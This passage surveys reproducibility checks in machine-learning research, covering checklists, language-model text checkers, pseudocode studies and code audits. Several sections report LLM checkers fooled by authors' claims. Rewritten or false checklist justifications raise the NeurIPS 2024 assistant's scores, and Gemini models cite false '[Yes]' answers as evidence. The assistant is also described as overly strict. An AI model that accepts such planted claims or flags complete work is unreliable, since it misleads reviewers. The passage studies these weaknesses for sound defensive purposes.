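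| Conference | Start of checklist | Slope before | Slope after | Did the checklist cover hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 0.81 | 11.74 | Yes |
| AAAI | 2021 | 1.05 | 1.92 | Yes |
| IJCAI | 2021 | −0.34 | 1.23 | Yes |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 1.62 | 2.17 | No |
| ICML | 2023 | 1.56 | 7.35 | Yes |

A reminder probably works best for hardware because authors know what they used and can report it in a sentence. Releasing clean code takes days of work, which a reminder doesn't reduce. Hardware reporting also rose slightly at ICLR, which never asked for it, and this suggests that something besides checklists also contributed.

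The before-and-after design has several weaknesses, and some of them could hide a real effect:

- **Ceilings.** The share of papers with open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. Before 2019 it was growing by about 3.5 points a year, and at that pace it would have passed 100% by 2024. A variable this close to its limit has to slow down, whatever the conference does, so expecting half of the slopes to rise is too demanding.
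- **Sudden jumps.** Suppose a checklist lifts reporting from 30% to 50% in its first year and the figure then stays there. The line after the checklist is flat, and the test counts a success as a failure.
- **Short periods.** ICML has only two years of data after 2022, so its second line simply joins two points.
- **Shared authors.** Researchers submit to several of these conferences. Someone who picked up a habit at NeurIPS in 2019 may have carried it to AAAI in 2020, a year before AAAI had its own checklist.
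- **Unequal changes.** The test counts only directions. The leap in hardware reporting at NeurIPS counts no more than the change in open datasets at ICLR, from a slope of −0.38 to −0.01.

Coakley and colleagues point to self-selection, since authors may choose a conference partly by its requirements. If careful authors prefer conferences with checklists, documentation there would improve without anyone changing their habits, and checklists would seem more effective than they are. Self-selection could explain finding no effect only if authors with thin documentation were the ones who moved to those conferences.

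Because of these weaknesses, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from checklists. But it makes it hard to credit them with the growth in open code, which was already rising by about four points a year before the first checklist.

### Intentions and accountability

The main objection to checklists is that they record what authors intend to do or believe they have done, not what they did. Magnusson and colleagues found evidence of this in authors' comments. Among authors who planned to release their code but had not yet done so, some answered "yes", some "no" and some "N/A". The tomato paper could truthfully promise AAAI in 2025 that its code would be public on publication, but its page, put up later, reads "code coming soon".

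Defenders of checklists can reply that their purpose is more modest. NeurIPS describes its own as a way to help authors reflect on their work, and a reminder can be useful even if nobody checks the answer. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Pineau and colleagues cite a review that found clinical trials were reported more completely after journals adopted a checklist called CONSORT. In machine learning, the best example so far is the reporting of hardware.

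Defenders can also argue that a written answer lets others hold authors to what they said. This only works if people can see the answer, and readers never could at the NLP conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied. They recommended publishing the answers, partly because references to specific sections would also serve as an index to the paper. NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper. The ACL conferences have done so as a standing rule since late 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), and authors who fill in the form misleadingly risk rejection without review. A program can test a claim such as "yes, section 4.2" much more easily than a bare "yes". The 2026 venue STAI-X makes claims even more specific by building its checklist around individual figures and tables.

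For papers submitted in July 2026, AAAI tells reviewers not to count a promise to release code or data later as evidence of reproducibility. It tells them to assume that any code or data missing from the submission will never be released.

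## Checking a paper's text with a language model

A checklist collects what authors say about their paper. A language model can look for the same information in the text of thousands of papers at little cost. For a detail such as the learning rate, finding it in the text is enough to show that the authors reported it. For released code, the text contains only a claim that the code is available and perhaps a link, so this check reaches only the first of the four levels.

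### How the procedure works

Coakley and colleagues published the complete prompt they used on their 56,800 papers, which makes their study a good model of the procedure. It has five steps:

1. A program extracts the text from each PDF. The figures are lost, but their captions and the words in tables remain.
2. The language model receives the whole text and one question per criterion. Each question comes with examples of what counts as a "yes" and what counts as a "no".
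3. For every answer, the model must quote the passage that supports it or explain why the paper's information is insufficient.
4. The researchers compare the answers with human labels, in this case for 400 papers from 2013 to 2016 that an earlier study had assessed by hand.
5. They read the quotations behind the wrong answers, revise the prompt and run it again, until the accuracy stops improving.

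The examples in the prompt define each criterion. "Python 3.8, PyTorch 1.9" counts as a description of the software, but a library name without a version number does not. "We release our code" counts as open code, but a promise to release it later does not. If the tomato paper states only that the program was trained in PyTorch on a GPU, it fails both the software and hardware criteria, because it doesn't specify the PyTorch version or which GPU was used.

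A language model can also handle negation, which often defeats a keyword search. A 2023 paper on blood glucose described its dataset as "not publicly available". A search for "publicly available" would count the dataset as open, but the model correctly answered "no".

The quotations let a person check an answer in seconds. An ordinary program can also confirm that the quoted words appear in the paper, which would catch an invented quotation but not an irrelevant one.

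Coakley and colleagues revised some of the human labels as well as the prompt. The earlier study had counted code as open only if the link still worked. Their model could not follow links, so they relabelled the papers by whether the text mentions a link. This was sensible, but the model's score on open code therefore reflects an easier task.

### From 20 variables to seven

The earlier study recorded 20 variables for each paper. Coakley and colleagues replaced the three on training, validation and test data with two, which record whether the datasets are open and how the authors split them. They dropped seven of the resulting 19 because one of the two answers was too rare, and three more because the model's F1 was below 75%. Of the remaining nine, seven describe a paper's documentation, and the other two record whether the paper is empirical and whether any author works in industry.

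Scores on the seven variables where one answer was rare mean little. Only five of the 400 papers explicitly named their research method, and the model answered this question correctly for 96.7% of the papers but had an F1 of 5.7%. On whether a paper reports a positive outcome, the model's F1 was 95.8%, slightly below the 97.0% it would have scored by answering "yes" for every paper.

The model could not reliably extract three variables: the research problem (F1 of 65.7%), the goal (65.7%) and the contribution (74.9%). The prompt instructed the model to look for set phrases such as "our goal is", but authors express problems, goals and contributions in many ways. Missing these variables does little harm, because researchers can rerun an experiment without a formal statement of its goal.

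A more important variable dropped for rarity records whether authors released the code that runs their experiments, rather than just code for the method. Only 18 of the older papers included such code. It is probably common enough now to test a model on, so the final list of seven partly reflects what papers contained a decade ago.

### Accuracy on fresh papers

Coakley and colleagues then labelled 160 random papers from the full set and compared the model's answers with their own. The counts below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

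| Variable | F1 | Papers with the item, by human label | Papers with the item, by model | Papers lacking the item that the model caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 94% | 70 | 79 | 81 of 90 |
| Open code | 93% | 74 | 81 | 77 of 86 |
| Open datasets | 96% | 119 | 124 | 34 of 41 |
| Data splits | 81% | 55 | 53 | 96 of 105 |
| Hardware | 96% | 55 | 57 | 102 of 105 |
| Software versions | 81% | 14 | 18 | 141 of 146 |
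| Experimental setup | 86% | 101 | 131 | 28 of 59 |

Six of the seven F1 scores were higher than on the papers used to develop the prompt, which may have been harder because they were older and came from only two conferences. The exception was data splits. Most of the errors there occurred because the prompt required a full division into training, validation and test data, so the model answered "no" for papers without a validation set.

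For every variable except data splits, the model found the item in more papers than the human labelers did. It counted 81 papers with open code, while the labelers counted 74. If it overcounts by the same proportion among 2024 papers, about 63% of them have open code, not the reported 69%. The sample of 160 papers is too small for a firm correction, but the direction of the error is fairly consistent.

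The last column matters most to a conference that wants to find incomplete papers. The model caught fewer than half of the papers that lacked an experimental setup, even though its F1 for that item was 86%. F1 can be high despite these misses because it doesn't count correct "no" answers. In one case the model accepted a passage saying that the hyperparameters were in the appendices, although the prompt included an instruction not to count such passages.

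Some disagreements are not clearly the model's fault. One 2021 paper states that its source code is in the supplementary material. This counts as open code under the prompt's instructions, and the model answered "yes", but the human label was "no".

The model's answers also sometimes changed between runs. When Coakley and colleagues ran it five times on the 400 older papers, its answers on pseudocode, code, hardware and software stayed the same for more than 95% of papers, but its answers on experimental setup stayed the same for only 74%. Running the model several times and sending the papers with mixed answers to a person would be an easy precaution.

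### Where models and human assessors disagree

Other tools check both a paper's text and its code. Reproscreener, an early example by Adhithya Bhaskar and Victoria Stodden, grew out of a 2022 precursor and has used language models since 2024. Coakley and colleagues point out that such tools must work around incomplete and unstructured papers, and would benefit if authors published the key details in machine-readable form.

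Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool, RECAP, and compared it with human assessors item by item in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*. Evolutionary computation looks for good solutions to a problem by repeatedly varying a set of candidates and keeping the better ones. The team assessed 168 papers from one conference track by hand, using a checklist of about 40 items. RECAP then answered the same items using GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Some team members wrote RECAP's instructions and others did the manual assessment, so that the human answers would not influence the instructions.

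RECAP failed on 13 papers because their code repositories were too large for the model to read. On the rest, it gave the same answer as the human assessors for 76.8% of a paper's items on average. Da Ros and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

RECAP's kappa was 0.67. Most items have three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "not applicable"), so chance agreement is roughly a third, and the kappa corresponds to an observed agreement of about 78%: (0.78 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.67. The disagreement was about 23%. Da Ros and colleagues misread the kappa as meaning disagreement on about 33% of the answers.

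Agreement varied enormously between items. It was above 90% for pseudocode, hardware and the number of runs, which authors usually state in recognizable form. The lowest figures concern problem instances, the specific puzzles or schedules on which researchers tune and test an algorithm:

| Item | Agreement | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Instances used for tuning | 16% | "No" against "not applicable" |
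| Instances used for testing | 39% | "Yes" against "no" |
| Tuning budget | 46% | "Yes" against "no" |

RECAP and the human assessors disagreed about testing instances mostly because they applied different standards. RECAP accepted general descriptions, such as the proportion of instances set aside for testing. The human assessors wanted something they could use, such as a list of the instances, the random seed behind the split or direct access to the files. More precise instructions might resolve much of the disagreement.

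In most of the papers, the authors had not tuned their algorithm on separate instances, so the human assessors marked the tuning-instances item "not applicable". In about 104 of its roughly 130 errors on this item, RECAP mixed up "not applicable" and "no". Both answers mean that the information isn't in the paper, but only "no" counts against the authors, so a tool that mixes them up will fault authors for leaving out details of tuning they never did. When Da Ros and colleagues treated the two answers as the same, the overall kappa rose to 0.75.

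### Why many flags are wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms when most papers are complete. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers submitted to a conference lack a required item, and the checker is right 90% of the time, both for papers that lack the item and for papers that contain it. It would correctly flag 90 incomplete papers and wrongly flag 90 complete ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
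|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Contains the item | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the checker's 180 flags are wrong, and this share rises as the omission becomes rarer. If only 20 papers lacked the item, 98 of 116 flags would be wrong. But a paper that gets no flag is very likely to include the item. In the table, only 10 of the 820 unflagged papers lack it.

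Long checklists make false alarms more likely. If a checker tests 15 items and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a complete paper has a 79% chance of getting at least one wrong flag, assuming the errors are independent. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to look at the passage, but it would be unfair to reject a paper because of one.

### The NeurIPS 2024 assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS tried out an assistant that was one of the first such tools used at a live conference. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Authors could upload a paper and its completed checklist before the submission deadline, and only they saw the results. For each of 15 questions, the model received the paper, the authors' answer and their written justification. It returned comments and a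 score, displayed to the authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement".

All 234 submissions got "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. Goldberg and colleagues had expected the model to be too harsh and had told it to use its lowest score sparingly. Because every paper got so many "needs improvement" ratings, the ratings did little to help authors see which problems were serious, so any value had to come from the written comments.

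Over 70% of surveyed authors found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. But the survey received only 78 responses, from 63 people, and authors who disliked the assistant may have been less willing to respond. Among the same people, the share who found the assistant useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to.

Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The model often marked information as missing when the authors believed it was already in the paper. In one case, it treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and marked details of the setup as missing. In another, it treated the research as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

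Most of the changes authors planned were to the checklist. Fourteen said they would write fuller justifications, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and more than half of the justifications they changed at least doubled in length. Longer justifications may help readers find information, but they don't make the experiment easier to repeat.

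The justifications can also mislead the checker. Goldberg and colleagues had another language model rewrite them without changing the papers, and the assistant's scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained false information, which the assistant accepted. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool can help authors but should probably not replace human review. Authors who only want advice have little reason to cheat, but they would have one if a good score helped a paper get accepted.

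### Newer models and authors' claims

Models newer than GPT-4 have also relied on authors' claims. Coakley and colleagues found an example with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The model quoted the authors' "[Yes]" from the checklist at the end of a NeurIPS paper's PDF as evidence that the paper had open code, but the human label was "no".

*Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this weakness with a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In ten test cases, the checklist falsely claimed that the paper had a valid code link, and the model took its evidence from the checklist in eight of them. In another ten, the checklist falsely claimed that the paper described its computing hardware, and the model relied on it in five. The model still quoted the checklist when warned in capital letters not to trust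 the authors' answers, although it reached the right verdict in 24 of the 30 cases overall. Only removing the checklist from the PDF reliably fixed the problem.

That remedy is easy to apply, and it suggests splitting the check into two steps. The first extracts evidence from the paper without access to the authors' answers, and the second compares those answers with the evidence. This keeps the authors' claims from being mistaken for evidence.

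On 76 NeurIPS papers, Opritoiu's model agreed with human labels 79% of the time on access to code and data, 80% on computing resources and 96% on experimental settings. For computing resources, it often answered "no" when the paper did give the details. Opritoiu suspects this was because he merged three prompts into one to stay within the limits of a free account. Coakley and colleagues put 20 questions into a single prompt and still got good results on hardware, so the number of questions may not be the whole explanation.

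Some newer tools avoid sending papers to an outside company. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. It chooses a suitable reporting checklist for a manuscript and fills it in with supporting evidence, taking 12.5 seconds on average. Of its answers on individual items, 88% were correct. Running locally is an advantage in peer review because several major AI conferences have advised reviewers not to upload submissions to language-model services (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*).

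*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more recent conference deployment, in which an agent compares authors' declarations with their code and its results, as well as checking the text.

### What the text does not reveal

Some gaps in text checking are technical and fairly easy to close. Coakley and colleagues and RECAP discarded the figures, so their models could not find a setting that appears only in a diagram. Opritoiu noticed that losing the figures in PDF-to-text conversion made extraction worse, and gave the model the original PDFs instead. Authors also often move hyperparameters to supplements to save space, and a checker that reads only the main paper will report them missing. The NeurIPS assistant did read appendices, but it stopped after 15,000 words.

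A link needs a different kind of check, because the paper's text doesn't show whether the link works. The text also doesn't show how much code the link leads to, so Coakley and colleagues gave a paper with partial code the same "yes" as one with a complete, well-documented repository.

False statements are harder to deal with, and a language model that read papers more accurately would not solve the problem. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the NeurIPS assistant could check only whether a paper claims to report error bars. Someone who invented the results could also invent the error bars and describe the hardware and software in full detail.

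Honest papers can also seem more reproducible from their text than they are. Opritoiu asked the model to predict the outcome for 40 papers that other researchers had already tried to reproduce. It was right about only 14, mostly because it underestimated the technical problems of running the code.

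## Pseudocode and other written detail as criteria

A program can find an algorithm listing or a learning rate in a paper's text, but this helps a checker only if papers with such details are easier to reproduce. The best evidence comes from Raff, who tried to implement 255 papers without the authors' code and recorded 26 features of each, including the kind of pseudocode it contained.

### From step-code to code

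Raff sorted the papers into four groups. One had no pseudocode, and the other three differed in how detailed their pseudocode was.

Suppose the tomato program trains in rounds, and after each round it gives more weight to the photographs it misclassified. "Step-code" is a terse outline that often sends the reader to other parts of the paper:

```
1. Train the network on the photographs.
2. Find the difficult photographs (see Section 3.2).
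3. Give them more weight and repeat until convergence.
```

Ordinary pseudocode is still high-level but seems mostly complete:

```
Input: photographs x, labels y, network f
set every weight w[i] to 1
repeat
    train f on x and y, using the weights w
    for each photograph i that f misclassifies
        increase w[i]
until accuracy on the validation set stops improving
return f
```

"Code-like" pseudocode reads almost like a program:

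```
w[i] = 1 for i = 1..n;  best = 0;  stale = 0
while stale < 3:
    train f for 1 epoch (SGD, learning rate 0.01,
        batch size 32, loss of photograph i times w[i])
    for i = 1..n:
        if f(x[i]) != y[i]:  w[i] = min(2 * w[i], 16)
    acc = accuracy of f on the validation set
    if acc > best:  best = acc;  saved = f;  stale = 0
    else:  stale = stale + 1
return saved
```

With the step-code, a programmer has to look up what "difficult" means and guess the rest. The ordinary version makes the order of the steps clear but not how much to raise the weights, so one programmer might double them and another might raise them by 10%. The code-like version gives the size of the increase, the learning rate and when to stop, but it doesn't describe the network.

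*Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about astronomy. Pseudocode fixes the inputs, the outputs and the order of operations, but it can leave out software defaults, numerical conventions and calibration choices. A language model may then write code that runs and looks plausible but gives the wrong values. The paper suggests also publishing a minimal working program and some intermediate results. For the tomato paper, the authors could publish the weights after the first round, so a checker could see where a new implementation starts to differ.

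### What predicted success

The papers date from 1984 to 2017, and Raff made his attempts between 2012 and 2017. He left out papers by people he knew well, and any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%).

He then tested each feature separately for a relationship with success. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the one he observed.

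| Feature | Papers reproduced | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (readings needed) | One: 45 of 45; two or three: 70 of 78; four or five: 33 of 57; six or more: 14 of 75 | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Authors replied to questions | Yes: 22 of 26; no: 1 of 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters specified | Yes: 138 of 192; partly: 3 of 8; no: 21 of 55 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kind of pseudocode | See the next table | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
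| Equations per page | Fewer successes with more equations | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | More successes with more tables | 0.010 |
| Authors' code available | Yes: 92 of 136; no: 70 of 119 | 0.213 |
| Computing hardware specified | Yes: 41 of 58; no: 121 of 197 | 0.257 |

Ten of the 26 features had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Equations and tables are the least certain of the ten. A standard correction for running 26 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which neither meets.

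Raff suspects that tables help because they give exact numbers to aim for, whereas graphs show results only roughly. Equations seem to make papers harder to read. The papers he needed to read only once averaged 2.25 equations per page, and the groups of papers he had to reread averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. He reproduced 66 of 80 mainly empirical papers but only 31 of 84 mainly theoretical ones, although every paper in the study proposed a method and tested it.

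Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. (The counts in the study's appendix give a p-value of 0.184, slightly lower than the one in the main text.) Because Raff never used the code, this result only suggests that authors who release code don't write much more complete papers. It doesn't measure how much code helps a checker who is allowed to run it, and there is separate evidence that running the code helps a good deal.

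Reporting the hardware had no significant relationship with success either, although this is the item whose reporting improved most clearly after conferences introduced checklists. It may matter more to someone who reruns the original code and wants the same numbers.

The most striking result concerns replies from authors, which aren't a property of the paper. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, often to ask about something the paper left unclear. He reproduced 46% of these papers and 68% of the rest, so he probably wrote mostly when he was stuck. The replies may have supplied the missing details, but he notes that getting an answer may also have motivated him to keep trying.

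### Why papers without pseudocode did well

If pseudocode were a good criterion, papers without it should have done worst. They actually came second:

| Pseudocode | Papers | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 58 | 73% |
| Step-code | 57 | 23 | 40% |
| Ordinary | 102 | 67 | 66% |
| Code-like | 17 | 14 | 82% |

A tool that only checks whether a paper has pseudocode would combine the last three rows. Papers with some kind of pseudocode then have a success rate of 59%, 14 percentage points lower than papers with none. This difference has a p-value of about 0.04 under the same kind of test that Raff used, so a tool that scored papers higher for having pseudocode would have favored the group with the lower success rate.

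Step-code accounts for most of this difference. The gap between papers with ordinary pseudocode and those with none could be due to chance. Papers with code-like pseudocode had the highest success rate, but there were only 17 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 94%.

Raff concludes that the successful papers without pseudocode explained their methods well in some other way. He needed one reading for 24 of those 79 papers, compared with about 14 expected if pseudocode and readability were unrelated. With step-code, readers often have to search the rest of the paper for details, and 29 of the 57 papers with step-code took six or more readings.

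Another possible reason is that authors may leave out pseudocode when a method is simple enough to explain in a paragraph. Raff reproduced 80% of the methods that took up to 500 lines of code and 47% of those that took more than 1,500. If the papers without pseudocode had simpler methods, they would have been reproduced often even with average explanations. In that case, deleting the step-code from a paper would not make it easier to reproduce.

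### Hyperparameters and readability

Hyperparameters are a more useful criterion. Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that specified them and 38% of those that did not. A checker can also look for them before attempting a reproduction. Raff counted a paper as specifying its hyperparameters only if it gave the final values for each dataset, or the range of values the authors tried and how they chose among them. Just mentioning a grid search, which tries every combination of a set of values, was not enough.

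The method of choosing hyperparameters matters because different search methods find different values. The 2023 review by Gundersen and colleagues cites a comparison of grid search, random search and Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. In that comparison, the choice of method caused substantial variation in the results relative to other sources.

Existing tools do not yet check hyperparameters this strictly. The closest criterion in the study by Coakley and colleagues is experimental setup, which a paper can meet by giving a few specific values, such as learning rate and batch size. Even with this looser standard, their model often failed to detect missing information.

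Readability has by far the lowest p-value, but Raff's measure of it is partly circular. He counted how many times he had to read a paper before he believed he had implemented the whole method. He would naturally reread a paper he was struggling to implement, so the score partly reflects how the attempt was going. A checker also can't know the score until someone has tried to implement the paper.

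The least readable papers, those that took six or more readings, were about three to six pages shorter than those in the other groups. Raff suspects that page limits forced authors to cut details. Appendices did not seem to help, since papers with an appendix were no more readable.

### One person's attempts

Raff did all the implementation himself, so the results partly reflect what he knew. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness. He made most of the attempts while building his own machine learning library. Some of the methods were well known, and he could consult lecture notes about them, so those successes may have depended little on how well the original paper was written.

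He also classified the pseudocode himself, probably after he knew the outcomes of many of the attempts. Whether a listing "feels mostly complete" is a matter of judgment, and a failed attempt could easily make the listing seem less complete.

He also did not record why each attempt failed. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, derivatives that readers had to work out themselves, and missing hyperparameters or other small details that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the published results were false.

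Some of the 93 failures might have succeeded with more time, since one paper took Raff four and a half years of occasional work. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) therefore models how long a paper takes to reproduce instead of sorting papers into successes and failures.

### Detecting pseudocode automatically

Pseudocode is common but has not spread the way open code has. Gundersen and Kjensmo found it in 177 of 325 empirical papers (54%) from two AI conferences between 2013 and 2016. Across the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, the share of papers with pseudocode fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2018, then rose by about 0.5 points a year until 2024. Over the same decade, the share with open code grew about fivefold.

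Labels and layout make pseudocode easy to detect. Coakley and colleagues told their model to accept any block labelled "Algorithm" or "Pseudocode" and any unlabelled steps formatted like code, but to reject steps described in ordinary paragraphs. On their 160 test papers, the model made few errors, all of them false alarms. For a paper on machine translation, it quoted a sentence mentioning the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items in pairs, as evidence of pseudocode.

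All three versions of the tomato pseudocode would get a "yes" from this check. To judge whether pseudocode is complete, a program would need to check at least four things:

- The paper defines every variable.
- Every step specifies a calculation.
- Every loop has a stopping rule.
- Every constant has a value.

Judging whether the steps are clear is the hardest part, because a phrase like "normalize the weights" may be clear in one field and ambiguous in another. A checker could have a language model implement the pseudocode several times and compare the programs. Where the programs differ, the pseudocode probably leaves a choice open.

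Checking whether pseudocode agrees with the released code is harder still. A checker must match each step to the lines that carry it out and confirm that the same data passes between them. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for code written by language models. It represents each program as a graph, with steps as nodes and an arrow wherever one step uses a variable from another, then measures how much of the graph of the authors' code the new program reproduces. With full access to tools, the models averaged 0.79 out of 1 on this measure. Only 23.5% of their programs gave the right outputs, so a program can follow the published steps closely and still compute something different.

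Authors could also have a language model write the pseudocode from their code, which would make the two match more closely. But *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) found that such pseudocode often omits data types, numerical precision and custom changes to standard operations. The pseudocode's wording can also leave the order of arithmetic unclear. For example, "add the bias and multiply by the rate" could mean (x + b) × r or x + b × r.

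### Giving coding agents more detail

Raff could only compare papers that differed in many ways at once. Coding agents let researchers change the information about a method while keeping everything else the same.

Xiang and colleagues did this with 100 functions from the code of 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. The agent received the paper's description of an algorithm and the rest of the authors' code, and had to write the missing function. A function counted as correct only if it passed all ten test cases. The researchers also compared each description with the original code by hand and listed whatever was missing or different. They then gave this list to three of the models:

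| Model | Correct with the paper's description | Correct with the missing details added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 47% |
| o3-mini (low reasoning effort) | 18% | 22% |

The improvement for DeepSeek-V3 is much too large to be chance, but the other two could be. The added details came from the code that defined the right answers, so they included choices that the tests required but another valid implementation might make differently. The missing details were of four kinds: hyperparameters, safeguards against numerical problems such as division by zero, common design choices such as how to split the data, and programming techniques such as stopping training early. Contradictions between paper and code were much rarer than omissions.

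These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones are probably better at guessing what researchers in a field usually do, but no model can reliably guess an arbitrary choice that the authors never wrote down.

An agent can also look for unstated conventions in related work. In *AutoReproduce*, Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025) had an agent read three closely related papers from the reference list, along with their code where available. This raised the score from 44.1% to 48.5% on the version of PaperBench that grades code without running it. In a separate test on 13 papers, it reduced the average gap between the agent's results and the reference results from 39.6% to 31.6%, counting a failed program as a 100% gap. The researchers ran this comparison only once per paper, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Agents usually got a model's overall design right but made mistakes in minor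 settings, and papers often left out how the learning rate changed during training.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) compares the value of written descriptions and working code. It reports that a collection of techniques from related papers, each linked to working code, raised one agent's average score on five PaperBench papers from 42.3% to 53.2%. Removing the code lowered the score by 4.6 points, while removing the written descriptions lowered it by only 1.1. With so few papers, these differences are only suggestive, and the collection lowered the score for some papers. Neatly rewritten code also misled the agent when it resembled the paper's method but wasn't relevant.

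None of these three experiments gave agents the same paper with and without pseudocode. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) provides the closest comparison, though it tested stored instructions for agents, not research papers. Agents completed 16 of 134 tasks with instructions in ordinary prose and 30 with a pseudocode version. They completed only 18 when the prose was shortened to the same length as the pseudocode, so brevity does not explain the improvement. When the pseudocode listed the inputs and outputs but not the exact form of the commands, agents completed only 13.

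## Checking released code without running it

When a paper mentions released code, the next step is a static audit, which inspects the paper and its code without running the code. A static audit takes far fewer resources than a reproduction, needs no graphics processors and can't damage the checker's computer. It can establish the second of the four levels of verification, that the artifacts are present, and it often finds faults that would stop the code from running.

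### From a link to usable code

A static audit starts by checking whether the paper links to code, whether the link works, whether it leads to more than a placeholder, and whether the repository contains what someone needs to repeat the experiments. A repository is the online folder that stores the code and the history of its changes.

Hicsonmez and colleagues answered these questions automatically for 55,377 papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Their program collects every web address in a paper's PDF, and a small language model picks the one most likely to lead to the authors' own code. The program tries to download that repository. If the download works, the model examines the list of files, some of their contents and the README, which introduces the repository. It records whether it finds training code, testing code and trained weights.

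The counts for CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, show how many papers drop out at each step:

| Check | Papers | Share of the 2,872 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a link to code | 1,962 | 68% |
| The repository downloads | 1,559 | 54% |
| It contains training or test code | 1,267 | 44% |
| It contains training code | 1,111 | 39% |
| It provides trained weights | 746 | 26% |

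About 35% of the links led to no usable code. Most failed downloads came from addresses that no longer work or never did, though the model sometimes picked a link to someone else's software by mistake. Some downloaded repositories held only a short README. Hicsonmez and colleagues remark that it is easy to find pages more than a year old that still read "code coming soon", as the tomato paper's does. A repository's popularity is not a reliable sign that it contains code, since some without any have thousands of stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

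The model's accuracy on new papers is unknown because the team adjusted the prompts until the answers matched a human analysis of 100 papers and did not label a second sample. They report that the remaining errors slightly inflate the count of papers with code.

### Why availability figures differ

Published estimates of how many papers come with code range from a fifth to more than three quarters. The lowest comes from *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents a system that writes code from papers and counts existing code along the way. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things:

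| Source | Papers | What counts as having code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | The abstract contains a GitHub address | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | The repository downloads and contains training or test code | 49% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Empirical papers at five AI conferences in 2024 | The text mentions a link | 69% |
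| Hicsonmez and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | The repository downloads and contains training or test code | 49% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | A program can fetch the code | 77% |

The first two rows cover the same three conferences. The abstract search missed most of the code because authors usually put the link in the body of the paper. The 69% is higher than the figures in those two rows because it includes dead links and placeholders and leaves out theoretical papers, which often have no code to release.

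The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain, since both describe NeurIPS 2025. The 77% includes 33% of papers that released code, data and weights, and 44% that released code but no weights. (Even with all three, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the results.) Salunkhe and colleagues also looked for code in the papers' supplementary files. They sampled 1,000 papers that are also on the preprint server arXiv, but the 77% covers only the 687 that their classifier could fully verify. If none of the other 313 had reachable code, the share would be about 53%, close to the lower estimate.

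Timing may matter too, because many authors release code late. Salunkhe and colleagues used a list of papers from July 2026. Hicsonmez and colleagues retrieved citation counts in January 2026 and probably downloaded the repositories around then, a month or so after the conference. At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of submissions came with code, but 74.4% of accepted papers had it by the final version, according to Pineau and colleagues. At ICML 2019, the figures were 36% and 67%. The second count excludes rejected papers, so late release accounts for only part of the increase.

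Magnusson and colleagues note that 24.3% of papers at NAACL 2022, an NLP conference, received a badge for open code. Only authors who applied could receive the badge, so the share of papers with open code was probably higher.

Hicsonmez and colleagues conclude that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five of their conferences. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, support this more clearly for training code than for code in general:

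| Conference | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, 2024 | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43.2% | 38.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| ICCV (2023 instead of 2024) | 46.0% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 48.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
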